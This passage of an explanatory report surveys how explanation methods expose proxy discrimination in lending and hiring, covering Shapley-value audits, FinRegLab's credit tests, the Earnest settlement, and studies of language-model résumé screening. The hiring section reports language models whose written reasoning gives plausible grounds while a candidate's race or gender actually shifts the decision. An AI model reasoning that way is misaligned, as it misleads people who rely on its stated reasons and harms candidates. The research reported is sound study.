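2. Calculate the Shapley values of its features for people in a second part of the data, leaving out the protected attribute.
3. Train another classifier, the "inspector", to guess each person's group from those Shapley values alone.
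4. Check on a third part of the data whether the inspector does better than chance.

An inspector is a classifier trained to predict a protected attribute from a model's attributions. If it succeeds, the features that help it most are the likely proxies. Attributions suit this test better than raw features because a model may receive a proxy and ignore it. Mougan and colleagues simulated 10,000 people with three features, one of them correlated with a protected attribute. When the outcome depended on that feature, the inspector succeeded more often as the correlation grew. When the outcome did not depend on it, the inspector stayed near chance, while a classifier using the raw features falsely indicated discrimination. On US census income data, the inspector distinguished racial groups better than a classifier that saw only the model's predictions. Education was a strong proxy, and hours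 worked per week mattered less.

Mougan and colleagues say a model that passes this test gives "equal treatment", but the test is much stricter than that name suggests. If the invented lender dropped postcodes and used 40 + 20T, tenure would still be more common in group A, and an inspector with enough data would still beat chance. Yet the lender would be applying one formula to everybody, using a feature that many people would consider fair. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, set a looser condition: explanations need only have the same distribution among people who match on the features relevant to the task, though someone has to decide which features are relevant.

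### Two Shapley values for race

An investigator can also include race in the Shapley calculation as a fact about the applicant, even though the model ignores it. Whether race then gets a value of zero depends on how the calculation fills in the features that are absent at each stage. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, distinguish two versions:

- The interventional version breaks the correlation between features. It fixes the known features at the applicant's values and draws the rest from the whole population: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
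- The observational version keeps the correlation. It draws the rest only from people who share the applicant's known features: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

A simpler example without tenure shows the difference. The score is 40 − 30P, the groups are the same size, and the average score is 29.5. An applicant from group B with a flagged postcode scores 10. In the interventional version, learning her race never changes the expected score, because the calculation still draws postcodes from the whole population. Race therefore gets 0 and the postcode gets −19.5.

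In the observational version, race's contribution depends on the order in which the features are added. If her race is added first, the expected score falls from 29.5 to 22, the average for group B, a change of −7.5. If her postcode is added first, it determines the score, so adding race changes nothing. Race's contribution is the average of −7.5 and 0, which is −3.75.

| Applicant in group B | Score | Interventional: postcode | Interventional: race | Observational: postcode | Observational: race |
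|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged postcode | 10 | −19.5 | 0 | −15.75 | −3.75 |
| Ordinary postcode | 40 | +10.5 | 0 | +14.25 | −3.75 |

On average across everyone, the interventional version assigns the whole 15-point gap between the groups to the postcode, while the observational version assigns 7.5 points to the postcode and 7.5 to race.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that only the interventional version is right. They think an explanation of a model should show how its inputs cause its output. If someone overwrites one input, the others stay as they were, so the calculation should not adjust them. Their simplest example is a model that returns its first feature, x₁, and ignores a second feature that always equals x₁. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The observational version gives the ignored feature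 a value of x₁/2 − 1/4, which is never zero. They also tested both versions on linear models, where they could calculate each feature's contribution directly, and the interventional version came closer. But they defined the true contribution as the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is already the interventional answer, so this result was almost guaranteed.

Lundberg and Lee's original SHAP paper defined the observational version but approximated it with the interventional one because that is easier to compute. Someone who runs SHAP software on a lender's model may therefore get a zero for race without choosing the version that guarantees it.

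Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg, reply that the right version depends on the purpose. For a refused applicant who wants to know what to change, they favour the interventional version. They trained a model on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of the values with the average, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the observational one gives some credit to features that the model doesn't use.

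They recommend the observational version for learning about the world from data, and suggest that it could also uncover a model's hidden reliance on a sensitive feature. They used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, to predict which of 25,535 Americans would die within five years. The observational version still gave body mass index some credit, because it is correlated with the features in the model. Race could likewise receive credit in an explanation of a lender's model that leaves it out, although they concede that simply checking for correlations would also find such proxies.

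In *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) dispute Chen and colleagues' conclusion from the loan experiment that the interventional version is best for most uses. They argue that this version separates the model from the setting in which people use it, which makes it unhelpful for judging the model's effects on real populations. It also runs the model on combinations of features that may not exist. The dispute remains open. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) sets out both versions and mainly uses the observational one.

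The observational version has two weaknesses for finding proxies, one of which is visible in the table. The applicant with an ordinary postcode gets −3.75 for race, although the rule gave everyone with an ordinary postcode the same score, regardless of tenure. The figure reflects how her group fares on average, so it would be a mistake to tell her that her race lowered her score by 3.75 points.

The other weakness is that a value of zero doesn't prove that the model treats groups alike. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, a score depends on a feature that takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the protected attribute is that feature's square. Knowing the attribute doesn't help predict whether the score will be high or low, so the attribute's observational value is always zero, even though one group gets only extreme scores and the other only middling ones.

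The observational value can also change when the model does not. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that, for the same classifier, an unused feature can get a positive value on one dataset and a negative value on another. This is a defect in a malware detection tool, but it would be less clearly a defect in lending. If the lender opened in a city where most people with flagged postcodes belonged to group A, its rule would burden group A instead, and the value's sign should flip.

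Comparing interventional values between groups seems the better way to expose discrimination through a proxy. It gives the same information about who bears the burden as observational values do, but keeps what the model did separate from where people live, instead of combining the two in one number.

### Models that could have used either feature

Correlation causes a different problem when the model uses both of the correlated features, because training can put most of the weight on either. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that if a proxy and an innocent feature are strongly correlated and about equally important, an audit of a single model has about a 50% chance of flagging the proxy. In their example of postcode and income, an auditor might find postcode third in importance and suspect discrimination, but retraining the model on the same data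 with a different random seed could drop postcode to eighth and put income third.

Breaking or keeping the correlation makes no difference here, since the same result provably holds for observational values when the two features have equal effects. The ranking is more stable when the features really differ in importance. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the ranking of two features flipped between retrained models about half the time when their effects were equal, but never when their effects were 1.1 and 0.9.

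Caraker and colleagues propose retraining the model at least 25 times and averaging the attributions. That suits a regulator who wants to know what a lender's way of building models tends to produce. It is less useful to an applicant the lender has already refused, because a single model made that decision. They say that the audit's conclusion depends on the random seed and not on the model's actual reliance on the protected attribute, but a different seed produces a different model, which may really rely more or less on the postcode. They acknowledge that SHAP correctly computes the values for each model.

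### A logical test for proxies

The basic abductive test checks only whether the protected attribute is among the facts that guarantee a decision, so it misses proxies. Sonna and Grastien extend the test with background knowledge, meaning constraints that all real people satisfy.

They show why the extension is necessary with two models that make the same decision about every real person. The models differ only on a combination of features that nobody has, such as a sex and a medical history that cannot go together. The basic test can find one model biased and the other unbiased, although no applicant could ever tell them apart. Their version therefore considers only people who could exist, and uses three definitions:

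- A feature is a proxy if, in some context, its value settles the value of the protected attribute. The context is a set of other facts that doesn't settle it alone.
- An explanation is a factor in proxy discrimination if it leaves out the protected attribute but every real person it fits has the same value of that attribute.
- A decision process is biased if, for at least one person, every explanation of the decision either includes the protected attribute or is a factor in proxy discrimination.

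Sonna and Grastien's example uses a simplified German credit dataset where every feature is either 0 or 1. The model rates a man called Yahya as a good credit risk. The explanation lists his age, his savings and the length of his last loan. It also includes that he is single and wants to buy a car. It doesn't include his sex, but no woman in the data is both single and borrowing for a car, so the explanation fits only men, and the researchers conclude that the decision is biased. Strictly, their definition requires checking every explanation for Yahya's rating, and they give only one.

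The example also shows how much the result depends on the background knowledge. Single women do borrow money to buy cars, and the constraint holds only by chance in one dataset. With even one counterexample, the explanation would no longer fit only men.

A larger limitation is that the test counts something as a proxy only if it determines the protected attribute with certainty. At the invented lender, if the groups are the same size, about 86% of applicants with flagged postcodes belong to group B. The postcode produces nearly all of the gap in scores, but it isn't a proxy by this definition unless some further fact, perhaps a particular street, makes the applicant's group certain. The abductive test can prove that a reason applies to only one group, but most proxies that matter in practice probably just make membership of a group more likely.

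Sonna and Grastien then argue that Yahya's decision is biased but fair. They construct a female counterpart who has the same age, savings and loan length but is not single, and the model rates her as a good risk too. If the two have the same underlying aptitude for repaying a loan, the model has treated like cases alike, and doing so may even require information about sex. The argument depends on a mapping between men's circumstances and women's that Sonna and Grastien assume, and anyone who rejects that mapping could reject the conclusion.

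### Deciding whether the reliance is justified

All these methods can show that a decision relied on a feature correlated with a protected attribute. But almost any useful model relies on such features, since income, schooling and job tenure all differ between groups. Fahimi and colleagues count reliance on a proxy as bias only when neither law nor ethics can justify it.

The investigator still has to make this judgement when using a statistical test. Ferrara describes a method called CONDOR for auditing rankings when the formula is secret. It removes the part of the ranking and of the protected attribute that task-relevant features can predict, then measures whether the remainders are still associated. If they are, people with the same relevant features rank differently depending on their group. The result depends on which features the auditor treats as relevant. Suppose tenure and postcode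 are unrelated within each group at the invented lender. Among applicants with equal tenure, group A still scores 15 points higher on average. If the auditor accepts postcode as relevant too, the gap is zero.

Causal definitions of fairness make the choice of acceptable features explicit. Popoola and Sheppard describe one that lets a protected attribute affect a prediction only through "resolving variables", which are features someone has declared acceptable. They also argue that explanations produced after the fact can never certify a fair process without causal assumptions. An attribution shows that the postcode lowered the score, and the data show that group B lives in flagged areas, but neither shows why those areas have more defaults, if they do. Local employers may have closed, or lenders may have refused the area credit for decades and so created the bad records themselves.

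Fahimi and colleagues propose a way to act on a finding, building on Lopez's taxonomy of bias. They put two questions to an explanation:

1. Does it reveal that the system based its decision on an identity category or a proxy for one?
2. If so, does the use of that category or proxy deviate from reality?

If it does deviate, and the cause is a structural inequality, the system has a fault that its provider can fix. A hypothetical example is a hiring system that marks down an applicant for attending a women's college. The explanation might also help the applicant in court. In the EU, it could support a presumption of discrimination, and the provider would then have to show that the system complied with the law.

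If the use of the proxy matches reality, the system is accurately reflecting an inequality in society. Fahimi and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses a loan and lists three reasons: the applicant's oldest current account is ten years old, she has four credit cards, and she has no real estate loan. The last reason looks neutral, and recognising it as a proxy for sex requires knowing that women have historically owned less property than men. The researchers still consider it a legitimate sign of financial reliability, so they think the remedy is to change who owns property, not the bank's model.

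The two examples use different standards of "reality". The standard for the hiring system is anti-discrimination law, under which sex should make no difference to a person's chances, while the standard for the bank is whether the feature predicts repayment. The hiring system might meet the bank's standard, because a model trained mostly on men's CVs could accurately reflect whom technology companies hire. Fahimi and colleagues admit this, and say that classifying a bias reflects a commitment to one version of reality.

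Their classification still helps in deciding whether to approach a court, a developer or a legislature. But a lender shouldn't treat an accurately reported inequality as someone else's problem. Fahimi and colleagues themselves say that such a finding can justify action against the institution, including a decision not to use the system at all. One less drastic option would be for the invented lender to stop using postcodes but keep the weight on tenure unchanged, which would reduce the gap between the groups from 17 points to 2. The lender might then predict defaults less well, and it would have to decide whether the smaller gap justified that.

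## What have explanations shown about lending decisions?

The invented lender could remove most of the gap between its two groups by dropping postcodes, because no other feature in its formula carried the same information. Real credit models can have hundreds of overlapping features, so it is harder to tell which ones led to a refusal or widened a gap. FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, worked with Stanford researchers to test how well explanation tools work on such models. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) gave identical credit models to seven companies that sell these tools, and ran open-source tools, including SHAP and LIME, on the same models. The results date from July 2023 and are anonymous, so a lender cannot use them to choose between the companies.

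### Testing explanations without an answer key

The researchers built four models from US credit-bureau records covering 2009 to 2017. Each predicted whether someone who applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012 would seriously default within two years. Two small models, a neural network and a logistic regression, used 44 features. The logistic regression adds up weighted features, as the Austrian employment model did. Two large models used 652 features and were more accurate. They were a bigger neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

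Nobody knew the true reasons for any of the predictions, so the researchers could not simply mark explanations right or wrong. They compared the tools with one another and with features picked at random, using three criteria:

- Fidelity, which other researchers call faithfulness, is how reliably a tool identifies features that matter to the model's prediction.
- Consistency is how often different tools identify the same features, or how often one tool does so across different models.
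- Usability is whether the information helps people do what the regulations intend, such as improve their chances of a loan or build a fairer model.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

US regulations discourage listing more than four reasons on an adverse action notice, so each tool had to identify four features for each of 3,000 applicants. XGBoost had estimated each applicant's risk of default at above 10%, the cut-off for refusal.

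Blattner and colleagues tested fidelity in two ways. In the nearest-neighbour test, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused applicant on the four named features. If those features explained the refusal, the model should usually refuse the matching applicant too. In the perturbation test, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. The table gives average results. Of the SHAP tools, it includes only those that chose the four features that raised the applicant's risk the most.

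| Model | Source of the four features | Look-alikes approved | Change in predicted risk | Applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large models | SHAP | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| Large models | LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Large models | Random choice | 33% | 0 points | 2% |
| Logistic regression | SHAP | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
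| Logistic regression | Random choice | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

LIME's reasons were barely better than random ones on the large models. LIME beat SHAP in the perturbation test on the logistic regression, perhaps because LIME fits a linear model and a logistic regression is close to linear.

SHAP's results also depended heavily on how features were ranked. Some tools ranked them by the absolute size of their Shapley values, ignoring whether they raised or lowered the risk. The resulting lists can include features that counted in the applicant's favour, which are not reasons for a refusal. With one such tool, the large models approved 24% of the look-alikes.

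A tool could do well on the nearest-neighbour test by naming a stand-in for the real cause, because people who match on one feature tend to match on related features too. The perturbation test helps an investigator looking for proxies tell the cause from the stand-in, because the researchers also changed the features most closely correlated with the named ones. On the large models, changing the features SHAP named always lowered the predicted risk by more than changing their closest correlates did. For LIME, this happened only 56% of the time.

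Even good tools often gave different explanations for the same decision. When two of the better SHAP tools explained the same refusal by a large model, an average of 1.8 of the four features in each explanation matched. Much of the difference came from near-duplicate features, such as payments 30 days late and payments 60 days late. Grouping the features into broader categories raised the overlap to between 2.1 and 3.1, depending on the categories.

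Explanations agreed less when the same SHAP tools explained different models. Only 30% of the reasons for XGBoost's refusals matched those for the large neural network's refusals, although the two models were almost equally accurate. An applicant refused by two lenders could therefore get two correct but largely different lists of reasons. Caraker and colleagues found a similar instability when they retrained a model on the same data.

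A correct list of reasons was also a poor guide to getting a loan. The researchers asked the companies for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the most successful method got everyone approved with four changes each, but 52% of those changes were bigger than any seen in the data over a year. For XGBoost, the most successful method got 98% approved but needed an average of 235 changes per applicant. Some applicants started a long way from approval, which made the task harder.

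Most of the features in these plans were not ones the companies had given as reasons. For XGBoost, the typical overlap was one feature in four, and 37% of applicants had no overlap. A refusal notice shouldn't be judged by whether it gives good advice, since a lender may have refused an applicant because of an old default that the applicant can't change.

### Features behind the gap between groups

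The four models had no access to race, location or estimated income, yet they still approved Black and Hispanic applicants less often than white ones. Lenders commonly measure this with the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the minority group / approval rate of the majority group

A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates, and many lenders treat 0.8 as the lowest acceptable value. With cut-offs set for an expected default rate of about 5% among approved applicants, the ratio was 0.66 for the logistic regression, 0.73 for XGBoost and 0.81 for the large neural network. Models that lenders use would probably do better, because lenders revise them after fairness reviews. The researchers had to infer race from surnames and addresses, so they will have put some people in the wrong group.

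Each tool named ten features as the main sources of the gap. Most of the tools considered both how strongly a feature was linked to race and how much the model relied on it. Two of them did this by comparing average Shapley values between the groups, much like the calculation for the invented lender. Three tools did not measure the model's reliance on each feature. One of these just looked for the features that best predicted race.

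Blattner and colleagues checked the answers by resampling the applicants so that a named feature had the same distribution in both groups. If bankruptcies were more common in one group, for example, they equalized the bankruptcy rates and recalculated the approval rates. Equalizing one feature named by a SHAP-based tool raised the adverse impact ratio by 0.17 on average, and these tools beat randomly chosen features 98% of the time. The three tools that did not account for the model's reliance on features raised the ratio by only 0.06 and beat random choice 19% of the time. Some of the features they named were probably proxies that the models hardly used.

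But resampling changes more than the named feature. People with several bankruptcies tend to have other defaults too, so evening out bankruptcies also evens out those defaults. Resampling on three randomly chosen features raised XGBoost's ratio by 0.10, compared with 0.24 for the tools' top three. The test shows that the tools found the right area of a person's credit history, but it cannot show whether they found the exact feature responsible.

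The researchers therefore also changed the ten named features directly, leaving everything else alone. The results depended on the measure:

| Model | Gap in average predicted risk, before → after | Adverse impact ratio, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.57 → 0.05 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| XGBoost | 0.57 → 0.51 | 0.63 → 0.51 |
| Large neural network | 0.56 → 0.48 | 0.67 → 0.60 |

The first measure is the gap in predicted risk divided by the standard deviation of the predictions, and lower values are better. For the adverse impact ratio, calculated here with a 10% cut-off, higher is better. In the large models, changing the named features slightly narrowed the gap in predicted risk but widened the gap in approvals. Only 4% of the tools' answers for XGBoost improved its adverse impact ratio.

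Blattner and colleagues conclude that changing the features some tools identify reduces disparities more than changing random features. This is true for average predicted risk, but their figures don't support it for approvals in the large models. One likely reason is that a feature in a large model can raise the predicted risk for some people and lower it for others, so no single direction of change helps everyone. The procedure also allowed some unfavourable changes.

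### Removing the flagged features

Removing the features known to widen the gap and retraining the model barely reduced the disparities and often made the predictions substantially worse. This is a traditional approach in US lending, and two companies recommended it.

When a feature is removed from a model with 652 features, retraining can shift its weight to others that carry much the same information. The model also loses whatever the removed feature contributed to predicting defaults.

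Automated searches for fairer models did much better. One method, joint optimisation, trains the model both to predict accurately and to keep the gap between groups small. Changing the weight given to the second goal gives the lender a range of models to choose from. Another method adds a second model that looks for disparities and feeds the results back into training. A third tries many combinations of features and settings without using race, and a separate team then checks the results for fairness. These methods substantially reduced disparities, with varying losses of accuracy, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary of the project. The improvements also held for a new set of applicants that included more Black and Hispanic people. No method was best for every model and every measure of fairness.

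None of these methods needs an explanation of the original model. That weakens the case for using explanations as a repair tool, though the comparison was not entirely fair because the data supplier had hidden the names of some features. The companies therefore could not fully apply the judgement that a lender's staff would use when reviewing a list of suspect features. Some lenders also worry that using race in training, even to reduce a gap, could count as unlawful discrimination. FinRegLab still sees a use for explanations in finding features so closely tied to race that a court might treat them as a pretext for using race.

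### Large loans, small loans and Simpson's paradox

An explanation averaged over all of a lender's customers can miss a problem that affects only some of them. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from white people and 1,000 from Black people:

| Loan size | White applicants refused | Black applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 20 of 200 (10%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| Small | 160 of 800 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
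| All | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

This lender refuses Black applicants more often at both loan sizes, but the overall refusal rates are identical. The disadvantage disappears from the total because the lender refuses large loans less often, and most of the Black applicants want large loans. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined.

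In *Shapley values and fairness*, Giudici and Neelakantan studied 157,269 mortgage applications made in New York in 2017. They trained models to predict which applications lenders would decline, using race, sex, income, loan amount and a few other features. They then calculated race's share of the total Shapley importance for all the loans, and again with new models for loans below and above the median amount.

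| Model | All loans | Small loans | Large loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 34% | 13% | 43% |
| Random forest | 3% | 1% | 91% |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. In one lending model of this type, race was the least important of seven features across all loans, but by far the most important for large ones. An auditor who checked only race's overall importance would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

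The 91% is less alarming than it looks because it is race's share of the importance given to all the features, not the share of declined loans that race explains, as Giudici and Neelakantan describe it. If none of the features predicted refusals well, race could account for 91% of a very small total. The models also had no credit scores or records of other debts, so race may partly have stood in for those. Since the models were imitating lenders' past decisions, their use of race does not prove that any lender considered it.

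This is probably not Simpson's paradox. Race hardly mattered for small loans, so the pattern did not hold in both groups. The pattern also remained in the combined data, where Black applicants were slightly more likely to be declined, and disappeared only from the random forest's explanation. The 3% and the 91% also come from two separately trained models, which may have learned different things. A better test would have been to take the model trained on all loans and explain its decisions on large and small loans separately.

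Their significance tests are also inconclusive. For each type of model, they compared the ranking of features for small loans with the ranking for large ones, and found almost no correlation (−0.08 for logistic regression and 0.02 for the random forest). They interpreted the first result as a significant difference between loan sizes and the second as no significant difference, although the two results are nearly the same. With only six features to rank, neither is strong evidence. The study's advice to check explanations separately for different kinds of loan is still sound, because doing so takes little effort and could reveal a problem that the average hides.

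### Earnest's refusal notices

In July 2025, the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

Much of the dispute concerned a scorecard that Earnest used for refinancing student loans. According to the settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the scorecard included each college's "cohort default rate" until September 2017. This is a government figure for a college's average loan default rate, so an applicant's score depended partly on how other people from the same college had repaid their loans. The office alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be denied loans or offered worse terms, but it gave no figures for the size of the effect. It also alleged that Earnest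 had never tested its models for disparate impact.

The office alleged that some of the reasons never reached the applicants, even though the scorecard should have been easy to explain, since people had chosen its features and weights. When employees declined an application by hand, they picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Various versions of the menu left out some of the educational features that the models used, such as the college default rate, the school's rank and the type of degree. If the real reason was missing, employees picked another one. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had declined the person, without any insight into how it had reached that decision.

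An inaccurate explanation of this kind can hide the fault it should reveal. Suppose an investigator had used the notices to count how often Black applicants were refused loans because of the college default rate. If the menu didn't offer that reason, the count would have been zero, however many such refusals there were. Applicants given no reason would at least have been prompted to ask questions, but those given a plausible wrong reason have little cause to ask about their college and might spend a year fixing something that made no difference. The settlement does not specify how many notices were wrong, or whether any of them concealed a refusal due to the college default rate.

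FinRegLab's tests would not have caught this problem. They measured whether tools found the right features. The feature names were hidden, so the researchers could not test the next step, in which a lender turns those features into the reasons on a notice. A lender could buy the best tool in the study and still give false reasons if the lender's menu of reasons lacked the true ones.

Even accurate notices would not have revealed every problem. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions, which the office considered arbitrary and unfair. That would be a form of label bias, which a list of features does not show.

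Under the settlement, Earnest must keep college default rates and school rankings out of its models and test the models for fairness every year. It must also have methods to ensure that its models are interpretable and that each reason on every notice can be checked for accuracy. A tool that gives accurate reasons for most applicants would not be enough for that last requirement.

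## What have explanations shown about hiring decisions?

A program that reads résumés can react to any word in them, unlike a credit model, which works from a fixed list of features. The best-known example is Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which Dastin (2018) described in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. In 2014, a team at Amazon began building models that gave job applicants one to five stars. The team trained 500 models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms. By 2015, Amazon knew that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked résumés down for the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and for the names of two women's colleges. They marked résumés up for verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

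The public learned of this only in 2018, from five people familiar with the project who spoke anonymously. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

A comparison of average scores could have shown Amazon that women scored lower. The list of words also suggested why, so the engineers made the models neutral to those words. But they could not rule out that the models would use other stand-ins for sex. Lenders face the same problem when they remove a suspect feature from a credit model. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because the tool also kept recommending unqualified people.

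Newer hiring software often uses language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. These models have no table of words and weights to read. Researchers usually start with a paired-input test, in which they give the system two inputs that differ in one attribute and compare its decisions. With résumés, they usually change the name.

### Realistic details bring the gaps back

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran paired-input tests on eight models from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. They took real résumés from IT workers, added names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked the models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings, from a short legal reminder to a long statement about fairness.

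When the prompt contained little else, the race gap in interview rates averaged 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's details, the race gap grew to as much as 12 points and the gender gap to as much as 7. Wherever a clear gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

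Careers pages often praise diversity, so Karvonen and Marks suspected that this language caused the gaps. When they deleted it from Meta's text, the gaps stayed about the same size. Details from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

Other changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. When the commercial models answered only yes or no, the race gap with Meta's details was 7 to 9 points. It was 4 points or less when they first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, and 5 to 8 points when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (The last two tests used an older version of Claude, Anthropic's model.)

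Removing names from résumés did not eliminate racial bias. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymous résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. Naming Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, instead of Georgetown or Emory raised interview rates by an average of 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. They found no mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name. In one case the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her government IT skills were transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because he lacked experience at modern technology companies. Either explanation would look reasonable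 on its own. This is an unverbalized bias, meaning that an attribute shifts the model's decisions but the written reasoning does not cite it.

### Editing race and gender inside a model

Karvonen and Marks found better evidence inside the four models whose internal workings are open to inspection. Each layer of a language model represents each word of a text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. If a model represents a candidate's race, its activations should differ in a consistent way between Black and white candidates. Researchers call such a difference a direction. Karvonen and Marks found and edited the race direction in each layer.

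1. Run the model on short invented scenarios that differ in the person's race, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers which always vary a lot do not dominate, and scale the list to length 1. This is the direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
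4. While the model reads a real résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

They did the same for gender and applied both edits together.

As an invented example, suppose each word has only two numbers, the group averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), and both numbers have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 7 and 2 along this direction, and their midpoint is 4.5. Suppose the same résumé produces activations of (6, 4) with one name and (3, 0) with another, which lie at 6.8 and 1.8 along u. Moving each to 4.5 turns both into (4.62, 2.16), so later layers receive the same input for both names. In a real model some differences would remain, because names differ in more than the race they suggest.

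A model could represent race without using it in its decision, so finding a race direction doesn't prove bias. Editing the direction tests whether the decision depends on it. The edit changes only the positions along the two directions, while the résumé, name and prompt stay the same. If the gap then disappears, the name must have been affecting the decision through something those directions carry.

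The table shows the gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four anti-discrimination wordings. Positive numbers favour Black or female candidates.

| Model | Race gap, little context | Race gap, Meta's details | Race gap, edited | Gender gap, Meta's details | Gender gap, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
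| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining gap was always below 2.5%, which is true of the averages, but some individual wordings left a larger gap. With one wording, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5 points.

The same edit also reduced the gaps between colleges to about 2 points or less. This is good evidence that the alumni line affected decisions largely by suggesting race, because the directions came from invented scenarios unrelated to these colleges. The researchers acknowledge that a college can also suggest prestige or region.

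However, the edit can change more than how the model treats race and gender. In Mistral's model, the interview rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%, while the rate for white candidates fell only from 34% to 33%. In Gemma-3 12B, both rates rose to 67%, from 59% for Black candidates and 48% for white candidates, so the edit also made the model more lenient overall. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

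A direction can also represent something closer to a judgement, such as expertise. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built an "expertise" direction by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences typical of a beginner. When they pushed a small Gemma model's activations along this direction while the model judged IT résumés, its hiring rate rose from 50% to 75%. Pushing the activations the other way lowered the rate to 25%.

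They also asked models work-related questions in which the user mentioned their race, gender or income. These details shifted the models' activations along the expertise direction, but race and gender had little effect on the reading level of the answers. If bias means a shift in decisions, a hidden shift that doesn't change them isn't bias. It might still be a useful warning, since Karvonen and Marks's models looked fair until the prompt named a company. They tried to predict from the models' internal features which ones would become biased, and saw a suggestive pattern, but had too few models to be confident.

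### Higher salary estimates for men

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a gender gap in the opposite direction when they asked models about pay. They turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into twelve versions, a male and a female one for each of six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the candidate's qualifications and past jobs the same. Five models read each version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert with fairness training. Each time, they estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

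Every model gave the male version a higher average salary estimate in both roles. The difference ranged from 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Differences between racial groups were less consistent. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were statistically significant for GPT-3.5, but none were for Llama.

Besides changing names, titles and pronouns, Keita and colleagues added wording such as "decisive" to the male versions and "empathetic" to the female versions, to imitate how people often describe men and women. Some of the additions suggested different jobs, such as "board committee chair" for a man and "people manager" for a woman, so a higher salary estimate for the man is not necessarily due to gender.

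The researchers therefore ran a second experiment on 300 of the résumés with four of the models. They combined the male name, title and pronouns with the female wording, and the reverse, to get all four combinations. They switched the name, title and pronouns under each wording and averaged the two changes in the salary estimate, then did the same for the wording. This is the Shapley calculation with two features, so the two effects add up to the whole gap. The table shows how much each part of the male version raised the salary estimate. Asterisks mark effects that could be due to chance.

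| Model | Recruiter: name | Recruiter: wording | Senior expert: name | Senior expert: wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | +1.03% | −0.19%* | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.45%* | +1.51% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.47%* | +2.85% |

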